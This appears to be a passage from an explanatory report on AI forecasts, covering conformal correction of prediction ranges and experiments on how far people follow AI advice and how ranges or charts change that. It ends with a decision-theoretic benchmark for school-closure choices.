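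2. Divide each miss by the width of its range. If the tool forecast 300 coats with a range of 250 to 350 and the shop sold 390, the miss is 90, the width is 100 and the result is 0.9.
3. Sort the results. Say they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 and 1.2.
4. Add one to the number of cases, multiply by 0.8 and round up. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so take the eighth result, which is 0.9.
5. Multiply the width of the next range by that number, and go that far on each side of the point forecast. If the tool forecasts 100 coats with a range of 80 to 120, the width is 40 and 0.9 × 40 = 36, so the repaired range is 64 to 136.

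If the point forecasts were in the middle of their ranges, the original ranges held every result up to 0.5, which is five of the nine. The repair works because a new case of the same kind, ranked with the nine old ones, is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. This is true regardless of how the errors are distributed or how inaccurate the tool is.

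The models Hobor and colleagues tested gave 95% ranges that held the true statistic only 9% to 44% of the time. After the correction, the ranges held it close to 95% of the time for most combinations of model and subject. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports near-perfect calibration after a similar correction, for ranges at confidence levels of 90% to 99.8% on order-of-magnitude questions.

The repair needs more past cases for higher levels of coverage. A 95% range takes at least 19, because with fewer the formula points to a position beyond the end of the list. Hobor and colleagues flagged groups of fewer than 15, a threshold too low for their 95% target. The method raises coverage by widening the range, without adding any knowledge about the question, and a range several times its original width may be too wide to act on. This version also centers the range on the point forecast, which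 fits coat sales poorly because a very good season lies much further from 100 than a very bad one. A variant preserves a lopsided range by measuring how far each past outcome fell beyond the nearer end, then moving both ends out by the same amount.

### When the average hides a bad group

Conformal prediction is designed to give the right coverage on average across all cases, but coverage often differs between groups. Suppose 80 of the chain's shops are in cities and 20 are in ski resorts, where sales depend on the snow. If the ranges hold 90% of the city outcomes and 40% of the resort ones, overall coverage is 80%, but a resort manager who trusts the 80% label will see sales fall outside the range 60% of the time.

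Islam and Mohammed, who both work at Field Nation, a marketplace for on-site technicians, studied monthly spending by 1,887 of its customers in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026). Their 95% conformal ranges held 92% of outcomes for customers with smooth spending, but about 74% for those who bought rarely or in irregular bursts. On public Walmart sales data, the ranges held 86% of outcomes for smooth items and 68% for irregular ones.

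Scaling the correction by the width of the tool's range helps if the tool gives wider ranges to harder cases. Running the correction separately for each group is safer, but each group then needs at least 19 cases of its own for a 95% range. Neither fix helps when conditions change, such as when a new competitor opens, because past errors are then smaller than the new ones.

Accurate point forecasts don't guarantee good ranges. Islam and Mohammed ranked 25 statistical and machine-learning methods, none of them chatbots, on both their point forecasts and their ranges, using the same conformal procedure to build every method's ranges. The method with the best point forecasts came eleventh on ranges. The correlation between the two rankings was practically zero (0.02) for customers who bought only occasionally, but 0.89 on the Walmart data. So the best point forecaster sometimes gives the best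 ranges too, but a buyer can find out only by scoring both.

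## How far people follow an AI forecast

Good probabilities and ranges help only if people use them, and early findings on whether they do seemed contradictory. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than a person, and called this *algorithm aversion*. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described *algorithm appreciation*, a preference for an algorithm's advice over a person's.

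Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, review later research on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. People mostly become averse to an algorithm after watching it fail, and they appreciate one when they have reason to think it competent or when the task seems objective. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output even slightly. Aversion and appreciation can both occur if people start out willing to follow a machine and lose that willingness when they see its errors. In that case, their reaction to an AI forecast depends heavily on whether they find out that it was wrong.

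### How much weight people give the number

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* comes closest to measuring how far people follow an AI forecast. Its 69 participants, who took part for a university course, played a city manager. They forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme, both before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations in advance and presented them as coming from either the city's "enterprise AI", a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

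Fitting the weight to all the rounds gives 0.55 for both the human expert and the personal AI, and 0.65 for the enterprise AI. Averaging person by person instead puts the human expert highest, at 0.44. Everyone also used the sources in the same order and on different tasks, so the experiment can't show that people trusted one source more than another. With any source and either method, people moved roughly 40% to 65% of the way to the advice.

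Whether that is too far depends on how good their own estimates are. If a person's errors and the AI's are unrelated, and neither tends to guess high or low, the best weight on the AI is

V / (V + A),

where V is the person's average squared error and A is the AI's. Suppose a shopkeeper's forecasts of coat sales typically miss by 40 coats and the AI's by 20. Then V is 1,600, A is 400 and the best weight is 0.8, so a shopkeeper who guessed 50 and then saw a forecast of 100 should settle on 90. At a weight of 0.65 the shopkeeper would stop at about 83. A weight of 0.65 is right for someone whose typical error is about 1.4 times the AI's.

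In one part of the experiment, people seem to have adjusted their forecasts too little toward the AI recommendations. When they saw recommendations from both AIs, their final forecasts were off by 30.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average of the two recommendations would have been off by 25.0. This comparison rests on one round per person, so it is only suggestive.

People can also ignore advice by never looking at it. In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. They saw it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters, and in 20% when it had ten characters and the time limit was eight seconds. Twenty of the 69 people never saw it in any of these rounds, partly because some attempts failed. The weight people give to advice already on the screen therefore overstates the influence of a tool they have to open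 themselves.

### Whether people forecast better with an assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a chatbot improves people's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 people made six numerical forecasts for the end of December, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea that month. Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models, which had no internet access. The researchers instructed one group's model to reason like a superforecaster, starting from similar past events and often giving a range with its estimate. They instructed the other group's model to be overconfident and to neglect base rates.

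People with the careful assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the overconfident assistant made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. This similarity is surprising because the careful assistant was more accurate on all six questions when the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly. Its forecast of arrivals by sea was 20% too high, while the overconfident one's was 471% too high.

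One question accounts for much of the puzzle. It asked for bitcoin's "hash rate", the computing power at work on the network. Many people apparently confused this with the price of a bitcoin, and most forecasts were far too low. The overconfident assistant tended to give high numbers, and its users' median forecast was about 100,000 times higher than the other groups' medians, which happened to bring them closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. But Schoenegger and colleagues chose to drop the question after seeing the data, so the ranking of the two assistants still needs a new test.

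Even on two of the other questions, users of the overconfident assistant did better than users of the careful one. A likely reason is that few people know the rough size of such quantities. Someone who doesn't know whether the world has 2,000 or 200,000 flights in operation gains a lot from a forecast that is 46% too high. The same assistant could do harm on a question where people already have a reasonable estimate.

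The control group also had a chatbot, an older and weaker model instructed not to give forecasts. Because no group worked without a chatbot, the experiment can't rule out that the assistants did worse than no assistant, although Schoenegger and colleagues think this unlikely. They also didn't ask people for a first estimate before giving them the assistant, so the results show how accurate the forecasts were but not how far people moved towards the advice.

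*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in Berkeley that included people without AI. The 78 participants worked in teams of three on live Polymarket questions about economics, business and international relations. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 had one of four language models. Teammates discussed the questions, but each person entered their own probabilities. Ming later sorted the people with AI by how they had used it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always forecasting 50% would score 25.

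| Forecaster | People | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6 (lower is better), hardly better than the people without it. Those who adopted the AI's answers beat people working alone but did worse than the AI, and would probably have done better by submitting its probability unchanged. Even the weakest of the four models scored 7.1 by itself. Another 30 people used a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Those among them who would have copied its answers scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI, so the adopters' gain in the first group seems to have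 come from copying.

The best and worst scores in the table come from nine people each. Teammates discussed the same ten questions, so their scores aren't independent. The people who reasoned with the AI also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to how they used it. Ming describes the comparison as descriptive and plans a larger study. The table is better evidence that an average can hide very different uses of AI than that a particular use produces market-level accuracy.

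### When the assistant keeps being wrong

To study how an AI's errors change people's deference to it, researchers need to control its accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used reasoning questions with known answers, half of them about physics, instead of forecasts. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

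The third experiment had 420 students. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students learned the correct answer after every question, and others never did. Some saw a one-line hint stating an answer instead of a conversation. The table gives the share of students whose final answer to the last question was wrong.

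| Format and feedback | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to discount the unreliable assistant. Without it, almost half gave up a correct answer they were very confident in to follow an assistant that had been wrong every time. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so the assistant's record seems to have had no effect when students couldn't see it. In the second experiment, which also gave no feedback, people rated the assistant as wrong more often when it had been, but they followed it just as much.

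Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls with evidence of errors, rather than building up. In the fourth experiment, on the first question, before the AI had any record, it persuaded people 83% of the time when it disagreed with them. The table doesn't fully fit this account, since students who saw the assistant proved right four times were then much easier to mislead (67% against 38%). A good record that people can check may also raise their trust and make a later mistake more harmful.

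People using forecasts get much weaker feedback than participants in these experiments did. They may not learn the outcome for months, and if an event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, they can't tell from that whether the forecast was bad. The assistant in the experiments was also instructed to argue for false answers. An ordinary forecasting tool makes less systematic errors, which may be even harder to notice.

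Demand planners, who decide how much stock a company will need, see sales figures regularly, so they learn how forecasts turned out. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, describe two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Planners lowered forecasts that ran too high and raised those that ran too low, and they made smaller adjustments as the system improved. They also reacted more strongly to errors when the system was called AI, even when it performed identically to the traditional model.

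According to the researchers, people expect more of AI and so feel more let down by its errors. The evidence that the name itself has an effect comes mainly from the laboratory, because the retailer changed its system and the name at the same time. Correcting a forecast that always runs high is sensible, but correcting the same error more because of a name is not. Rebekah Brau, one of the researchers, warns that such reactions could make stock levels more volatile and raise costs.

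### When only the label changes

Herold and colleagues found that people responded to an AI's record much as they did to a person's, and less strongly to the same record when it was attributed to dice. Their 900 participants, of whom they analysed 810, all saw the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures. Each sequence was described as an AI's stock predictions, a human's stock predictions or rolls of dice, and participants chose whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Compared with a mostly failing record, a mostly successful one raised the share who did so by 61 percentage points for the human, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice. The difference between human and AI was not significant in a simple comparison but was significant in a more detailed model.

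At the end, participants chose whether an AI or a human would predict one more round. About four in five of those who had seen only dice picked the AI. Of those who had already seen an AI's record, 65% picked it again after hearing that their own bets had gone well, and 47% did after hearing that they had gone badly. Most of those who had seen human forecasters switched to the AI, 75% after good news and 88% after bad. People who hadn't yet seen the AI perform were the most likely to choose it, which fits the idea that trust starts high.

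Investors have shown the opposite preference. In *Man vs. Machine* (2024), Stradi and Verdickt showed 1,800 American investors the same forecast of a 5% annual return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The text credited it to analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, to Goldman Sachs analysts using AI, or to an AI model alone. On average, investors moved their own expectations about halfway to the forecast, but they moved less when the analysts used AI. They rated the forecast from the AI alone as the least credible. The missing bank name may explain part of that low rating, but it can't explain the smaller shift for analysts using AI, who were still identified as Goldman Sachs analysts. Naming ChatGPT as the source in a follow-up experiment didn't restore trust.

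Yet conversations with AI move people more than human advice does. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded people in 83% of cases and human advisers in 65%. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing that fund by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered the better fund's share by almost 30. Human advisers had significantly less influence. Telling people that a bank with an interest in the outcome provided the chatbot didn't weaken its effect.

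These results are compatible if people distrust the label "AI" but find what a chatbot writes convincing. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the AI changed 42% of answers through conversation and 17% through a one-line hint. Doubts about AI in general may therefore do little to keep readers from being persuaded when a forecasting assistant explains its number.

### First estimates and expertise

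People who make their own forecast first are less swayed by an AI's, which can make their final forecast better or worse. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people who saw recommendations from both an enterprise AI and a personal AI gave a weight of 0.37 to the enterprise AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first forecast. In some rounds, the researchers set the enterprise AI's recommendation so that the average of the two was exactly right. People still missed by 24.9 on average, and the fitted weights suggest that most of this error came from sticking to their first forecast.

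Confidence makes people harder to persuade, especially when their first answer is right. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for the wrong answer persuaded people who were initially right 82% of the time when they were 50% confident, and 60% of the time when they were 90% confident. For people who were initially wrong, more confidence lowered the rate at which the AI persuaded them only from 83% to 77%. Knowledge gives some protection against bad advice, but it is far from complete. This is also a reason to have people write down an estimate and their confidence in it before they see the forecast, as long as they are then willing to revise it. In Ming's study, the nine people who used AI only to check an earlier guess did worse than if they had always said 50%.

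Experts should defer less to an AI forecast, because the smaller a person's own errors, the less weight they should give the AI. It is less clear whether they do. Schoenegger and colleagues found that better and worse forecasters gained equally from an AI assistant, but they measured skill with only a few short questions. In Ming's study, intelligence test scores strongly predicted accuracy among people without AI, but hardly at all among people with it. Knowledge of AI, unlike forecasting skill, can increase deference. Stradi and Verdickt found that investors who scored higher on a short quiz about AI moved further towards forecasts from analysts who used it.

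John Aloysius, one of McKinley's co-authors, recommends that planners change the forecast only when they know of a special event that it doesn't account for, such as a supplier's strike or a competitor's supply problems. Planners who follow this advice need to know what information the forecast already includes, which they can't learn from the number alone.

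## Whether adding a range makes people follow the forecast less

In most experiments, people follow a forecast about as much, or slightly more, when it comes with a range of moderate width. They follow it less when the range is very wide, and in some experiments they followed it less for reasons that remain unclear. Some advisers avoid prediction intervals because they expect any sign of doubt to put people off, but an interval at least shows planners how far off a forecast might be.

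### Why either effect is plausible

People often assume that someone who sounds more confident knows more, which psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. It predicts that more precise advice is more persuasive, so a forecast of "100 coats" should persuade a shopkeeper more than "100 coats, and probably between 80 and 140". Some experiments support this. In the research that Gaertig and Simmons review, people tend to choose advisers who give more precise estimates.

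The same review reports that people prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when they can't easily check who was right, but that overconfident advisers lose this advantage once people can see their records. Users of AI forecasts often wait months for an outcome, so this preference could be strong in their case.

The opposite prediction is that a range makes people follow a forecast more, because most people know the future is uncertain and find a forecaster who admits some doubt more credible than one who claims to know exactly what will happen. Joslyn and LeClerc found in 2016 that people trusted scientists' climate projections more when they included a 90% interval. In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues found no loss of trust from numerical ranges.

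A range also lets readers check their own guess. A shopkeeper who guessed 50 coats may think a forecast of "100" is reasonably close. If the forecast is "100, and probably between 80 and 140", the shopkeeper learns that 50 is unlikely and may give it up more readily.

### "Not sure" is different from a range

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) helps to explain why there is evidence for both predictions. In its 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and made a forecast. Most then rated the advice, and some chose between two advisers.

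People judged confident advisers more favorably than advisers who said they were "not sure". They didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, giving a numerical probability or saying that one event was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

An adviser can state an uncertain forecast confidently, as in "There is a 60% chance of selling at least 100 coats." People penalize hesitant wording, as in "I'm not sure, but 100," where the forecast itself is precise. Chatbots often use hedging phrases of this kind, and the effects of these phrases need separate evidence.

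These studies measured how people judged advice, which can differ from how they use it, because people might think well of an honest adviser and still submit their own estimate.

### Twelve experiments with and without a range

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people follow the advice. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, all in the United States and recruited online. The advice came from a statistical model in ten studies and from a human adviser in two.

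In the largest study, 3,842 people first saw the model's forecasts for 13 recent American football games next to the real scores. They then guessed the total score of each of 13 upcoming games, based on the start time, the teams, their wins and losses, and the average points they had scored and allowed. Afterward, participants saw the upcoming games again in random order, with their own guess beside the model's. Some saw only the model's best guess, while others also saw a 75% range extending 15 points above and below it. For each game, participants chose which of the two guesses to submit, and earned 25 cents for an exact answer and less for a near miss.

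The table shows how often people chose the advice over their own guess. Two studies measured the weight of advice instead.

| What people forecast | Participants | Best guess only | With a range | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 381 | 32.3% | 35.4% | No |
| Basketball | 377 | 18.7% | 25.0% | Yes |
| Basketball, one choice for all games | 376 | 10.4% | 17.5% | Yes |
| Baseball | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% | No |
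| Baseball | 1,222 | 39.6% | 40.5% | No |
| Baseball, human adviser, random advice | 1,233 | 31.1% | 35.4% | Yes |
| Baseball, good or random advice | 1,205 | 30.1% | 32.4% | No |
| Football | 1,156 | 35.3% | 39.1% | Yes |
| Football | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% | Yes |
| Football, weight of advice | 1,166 | 0.30 | 0.32 | No |
| COVID-19 deaths, weight of advice | 3,622 | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Other people's preferences, human adviser | 1,959 | 34.8% | 40.6% or 40.8% | Yes |

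In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of those. The exception was a baseball study in which they followed it one percentage point less. Across the sports studies where people made choices, the increase averaged about three percentage points.

Three points is small compared with the share of people who ignored the advice entirely. Whenever the researchers designed the advice to be good, it was more accurate than the participants' own guesses. Yet in the largest study people still rejected it about two thirds of the time, with or without a range. The evidence therefore gives presenters no reason to drop the range to keep people following the forecast, or to expect the range to persuade people who distrust the forecast.

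In one baseball study, adding a range also didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants got sound forecasts, and others got the same forecasts with a random error of five to eight hits added or subtracted. People chose the sound forecasts about eight percentage points more often, but the range had the same effect on how often they chose either kind.

Research on overconfident advisers suggests that seeing an adviser's record could change how people respond to a range. Gaertig and Simmons tested this in three baseball studies by showing some participants the adviser's recent forecasts and the results. The record made people less willing to follow the advice in two of the studies, by four to five points, and more willing in the other, by nine points. It did not significantly change the effect of the range in any of the three. However, participants never learned the outcomes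 of their own choices during the study, and people who follow a forecast and then see the result fall outside its range may react differently.

### Why small studies disagree

An effect of three points is hard to detect. Suppose 50% of people follow a bare number and 53% follow a number with a range. Each answer is a yes or a no with a variance of about 0.25, so the difference between two groups of n independent answers has a standard error of √(0.5/n). To have an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the usual 5% level, a study needs a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. That gives

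n = 0.5 × (2.8 / 0.03)² ≈ 4,360 answers per group.

With 100 answers per group, the standard error is about seven points. The estimated gap would have the wrong sign about a third of the time, and it would be statistically significant only if it were at least about 14 points, nearly five times the true gap. Studies of this size will produce many null results, some reversals and a few large effects, even if the true effect is the same in all of them.

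The answers also have to be independent, but several answers from one person are not, because some people trust models in general and others don't. The largest football study had about 47,000 usable answers, but its standard error was about one percentage point, more than twice what 47,000 independent answers would give.

In the table, the first basketball study and the largest football study found similar gaps, 3.1 and 2.6 points, but only the football result is statistically significant. The basketball study had 381 participants, and its result is compatible with anything from a loss of three points to a gain of nine. Gaertig and Simmons say that many of their studies were probably too small. Most of the experiments with machine-learning models had between 79 and 240 participants, so they can detect only much larger effects.

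### When the range rules out the reader's own guess

The average of three points combines two different reactions. Gaertig and Simmons split the answers by whether a participant's first guess fell inside or outside the range. For the groups that saw only a best guess, they used the range those people would have seen. Participants made their first guess before seeing any advice, so the comparison between formats is fair.

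| What people forecast | First guess inside the range: without → with | First guess outside the range: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Football, largest study | 23.6% → 26.5% | 56.2% → 60.5% |
| COVID-19 deaths, weight of advice | 0.43 → 0.37 | 0.49 → 0.56 |
| Preferences, 95% range | 31.7% → 28.2% | 36.3% → 46.3% |

In the COVID-19 and preference studies, seeing a range made people whose guess was already inside it stick to that guess slightly more, although the change in the preference study could be due to chance. People whose guess was outside the range moved further towards the advice. The range significantly increased deference among people outside it in eight of the 11 studies that allowed this analysis, and among people inside it in only two.

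The average effect of a range depends on how many readers' first guesses fall outside it. A shopkeeper who guessed 90 coats can read "between 80 and 140" as confirmation and keep the guess, but one who guessed 50 can't. The share of guesses outside the range depends on how wide the range is and how well readers know the subject. It was 76% in the COVID-19 study but only 5% to 30% in the sports studies.

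This may be why the range had so little effect in three of the four baseball studies, where it extended nine hits either side of the best guess and contained at least 80% of first guesses. It can't be the full explanation, because the range contained 95% of first guesses in the basketball study with the second-largest gain. That study was small, though, and the gain may be partly luck.

Participants in the preference study also rated the advice as more accurate when it had a range (about 5.7 versus 5.4 on a nine-point scale), even though the best guesses were the same. Their ratings of their own guesses didn't change, so the range seems to have raised their opinion of the adviser more than it lowered their opinion of themselves. Gaertig and Simmons hadn't planned this analysis and treat it as exploratory.

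### Charts and full distributions

Forecasts often appear as charts, which can show much more than a range. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) asked 95 people to estimate monthly rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a machine-learning model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction. The other four saw it marked on a curve of the model's predictive distribution, which was narrow, wide, lopsided or two-humped.

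McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing the distribution, whatever its shape, made people agree more with the model, but their statistics support this only weakly. Differences between the five groups were marginally significant for final estimates (p = 0.07) and not significant for how much people changed their estimates (p = 0.17). With about 19 people per group, the data are consistent with a small gain like the one Gaertig and Simmons found, but also with no effect.

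The two-humped curve produced the most worrying result. The marked prediction was the average of the two humps, a rent with a low predicted probability. People who saw this curve still ended up at least as close to the marked number as people who saw no curve. They may have followed the mark and paid little attention to the shape, though most had a strong understanding of probability and should have found the curve easy to read.

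Leffrang and Müller found in *Should I Follow this Model?* that one kind of chart made people follow a model's forecast less. In June 2021, 79 first-year students forecast how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy one, two and three weeks later in nine unnamed countries. They then saw a model's forecast and could revise their own. Each student saw forecasts in three formats: a single line, a line inside a shaded 95% interval, and an *ensemble display*, which draws 20 possible futures as separate lines around the main one.

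Adding a shaded interval made no detectable difference to how closely students followed the forecast. With the ensemble display, students changed their forecasts by less than half as much as with the single line, and finished about 45% further from the model. This probably made their forecasts less accurate, because the model's median error was 10.9 beds, compared with 17.7 for the students. The average errors were about equal, however, because of large misses.

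The figure for changes is sensitive to how Leffrang and Müller treated students who changed nothing. They analysed logarithms, which don't exist for zero, so they added 0.001 to changes of zero. On that scale, a student who changed nothing counts as an extreme case, and a few extra students who ignored the model could produce most of the effect. The distance from the model doesn't have this problem and also suggests that students followed the model less, so the reduction is probably real.

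In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasts*, Leffrang and Müller (2025) compared the same three formats in a larger experiment with 239 people. They report a U-shaped relation between the display and forecasting performance and recommend interval plots, which suggests that the shaded interval did better than both the bare line and the many lines. Twenty diverging lines make a forecast look much less certain than a sentence with two numbers, even when both describe the same distribution.

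### Chance or the model's ignorance

An AI's range can be wide because the outcome depends on chance, such as the weather in a ski season, or because the model lacks information that somebody else has. Researchers call uncertainty due to chance *aleatory* (or aleatoric) and uncertainty due to missing knowledge *epistemic*. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) review evidence that people distinguish the two, and note that they can combine, as when someone expects a military operation to succeed most of the time but doubts the assumptions behind that estimate.

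In a talk, *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023) used this distinction to explain the conflicting research. They predicted that a precise number would seem more credible when people think the answer is knowable, and a range when they think it is random. In one study, 199 people judged statements about the total points in two basketball games, one already played and one due that evening. Five people had supposedly given the totals, which ranged from exactly 203 points to "140 to 260". For the finished game, narrower answers got better ratings. For the upcoming game, a moderate range got the best ratings, and both the exact number and the widest range did worse.

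Most forecasts concern events that people see as at least partly random, so this account fits the finding that ranges rarely make people follow a forecast less. If it is right, readers will also expect precision about things they think can already be known, such as a company's sales last month.

One of Gaertig and Simmons's own results doesn't fit. In the preference study, participants estimated how many of 100 people in an earlier survey preferred, say, politics to sports. The answers already existed, yet adding a range raised deference by about six points, one of the larger gains in the table. Guessing strangers' tastes may feel random even after the survey is over. The studies also differ in that Rude and colleagues replaced the exact number with a range, while Gaertig and Simmons gave both, as in "56, and probably between 50 and 62."

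In two experiments with AI advice, researchers told people which kind of uncertainty they faced. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) had 80 people estimate house prices before and after seeing a range from an AI. The ranges extended from 3% to 90% either side of the middle, so for a house valued at $100,000, the narrowest was $97,000 to $103,000 and the widest was $10,000 to $190,000. The researchers told half the participants that the uncertainty came from variation in the data, and the other half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge.

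People gave the AI less weight when its range was wider. They also relied on it much less when their own first estimate was inside the range, as in the American studies. The stated reason for the uncertainty made no significant difference, though the effect of width tended to be stronger when the uncertainty was attributed to the AI's lack of knowledge (p = 0.08).

In a second experiment, with another 80 people, Holstein and colleagues told one group how much of the uncertainty came from each source, while another group saw only the combined range. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the breakdown and 0.48 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the group with the breakdown, the average weight was 0.88 when both sources were "very low" and 0.18 when both were "very high". In the "very high" case, at least half of the answers didn't move towards the AI at all.

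Holstein and colleagues had no group that saw a single number, so their results show that people rely less on a wide range than on a narrow one, but not that they rely less on a range than on a single number. Relying less on the wide ranges was also sensible in the first experiment, because the researchers had moved the middle of each range away from the true price in proportion to its width.

In *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 participants predicted health insurance costs with help from an AI. Telling them about uncertainty due to chance or to gaps in the model's knowledge significantly reduced their reliance on the AI, compared with giving a prediction alone. Information about chance reduced reliance more. Yet participants were modestly more satisfied with the system and found it more useful when it told them about the uncertainty.

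### What could reconcile the results

Width explains much of the disagreement. In the preference study, the 75% and 95% ranges had the same effect, but both were fairly narrow, spanning about 12 and 20 people out of 100. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that readers mostly value a range as a sign that the adviser has considered uncertainty, as long as it isn't too wide to be informative. Holstein and colleagues used ranges far beyond that limit. A very wide range also contains almost everyone's first guess, so few readers have a reason to change their minds.

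The apparent effect of a range also depends on how a study measures deference. Suppose a shopkeeper who guessed 50 coats sees a forecast of 100 and moves to 90, for a weight of advice of 0.8. Another shopkeeper who guessed 50 sees "100, and probably between 80 and 140" and moves to 80, the nearest value in the range, for a weight of 0.6. The second shopkeeper has accepted everything in the forecast, but the weight is lower. In most of Gaertig and Simmons's studies, participants had to choose between two numbers, so they couldn't move partway. This difference in measures can't explain everything, because a range also slightly increased the weight of advice in the two studies where they used that measure.

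The insurance experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. Its subject may be part of the reason. Gaertig and Simmons suspect that people tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions than in sports, and insurance costs, though a financial question, are related to health and have real stakes. Chance can also exaggerate an effect more easily in a sample of 240 participants.

It is also unclear whether people are put off more by uncertainty from chance or from ignorance. Chance put people off more in the insurance experiment, while the house-price experiment found no significant difference, with a slight lean towards ignorance. Rude and colleagues' account implies that a range should be more credible when the uncertainty comes from chance, but people can find a forecast credible without following it. A reader who believes an AI's statement that an outcome is largely random may conclude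 that their own guess is nearly as good as the AI's.

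## Whether a range or distribution leads to better decisions, and how to draw it

People can follow a forecast closely and still make bad decisions. To judge those decisions, researchers need to compare them with what the best possible user of the same forecast would have done.

### What the best user would do

Suppose a school district must decide tonight whether to close its schools tomorrow. Closing costs 2 points, for the make-up day. Staying open costs nothing unless six or more inches of snow fall, and then the accidents cost 10. If the chance of heavy snow is p, staying open costs 10p on average. Closing is cheaper when 10p is more than 2, so the district should close when the chance exceeds 20%. In general, the *cost-loss threshold* is

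cost of protecting yourself / loss that the protection prevents.

If closing prevented only 8 of the 10 points of harm, the threshold would rise to 25%.

A forecast of "4 inches" doesn't show whether the chance of six or more inches is above the district's threshold. With the same best guess, that chance might be 5% in settled weather and 30% with an erratic storm. A range narrows it down but may not settle the question. If the median is 4 inches and the 80% range is 2 to 7 inches, with 10% left over on each side, the chance of six or more could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

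The benchmark also shows how much a better format could improve decisions. Suppose half of all "4 inches" days carry a 5% chance of heavy snow and half carry a 30% chance. Someone who sees only "4 inches" but knows the long-run record would estimate a 17.5% chance every time and do best by staying open, losing 1.75 points on average. Someone who also sees the probability would stay open on the 5% days, losing 0.5 points on average, and close on the 30% days, losing 2, for an overall average of 1.25. Showing the probability saves at most half a point a day, however well the forecaster presents it. If every "4 inches" day had a 5% chance, it would save nothing.

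### Why experiments mislead without a benchmark

Many experiments score a choice by what happened next, which can mark good choices as wrong. Over ten days with a 30% chance of heavy snow, closing would lose 20 points on average and staying open would lose 30, so closing is the right choice. But the snow wouldn't come on about seven of those days, and these experiments would mark closing wrong each time.

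Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should instead score choices as Guo and colleagues do, against the best use of the information each participant had. To do this, researchers need to tell participants how their choices will be scored and give them enough information about the forecasts to work out the chances. Otherwise, a participant worried about accidents might close schools at a 10% chance and another worried about lost lessons might close them at 50%, and neither would be making a mistake. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that found fault with people's choices, only 10 had given participants enough information to identify the best choice in at least one version of the task.

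With a proper benchmark, researchers can also tell whether people misread the display or read it correctly and then chose badly. A better chart can fix only the misreading.

### Snow, ice and production plans

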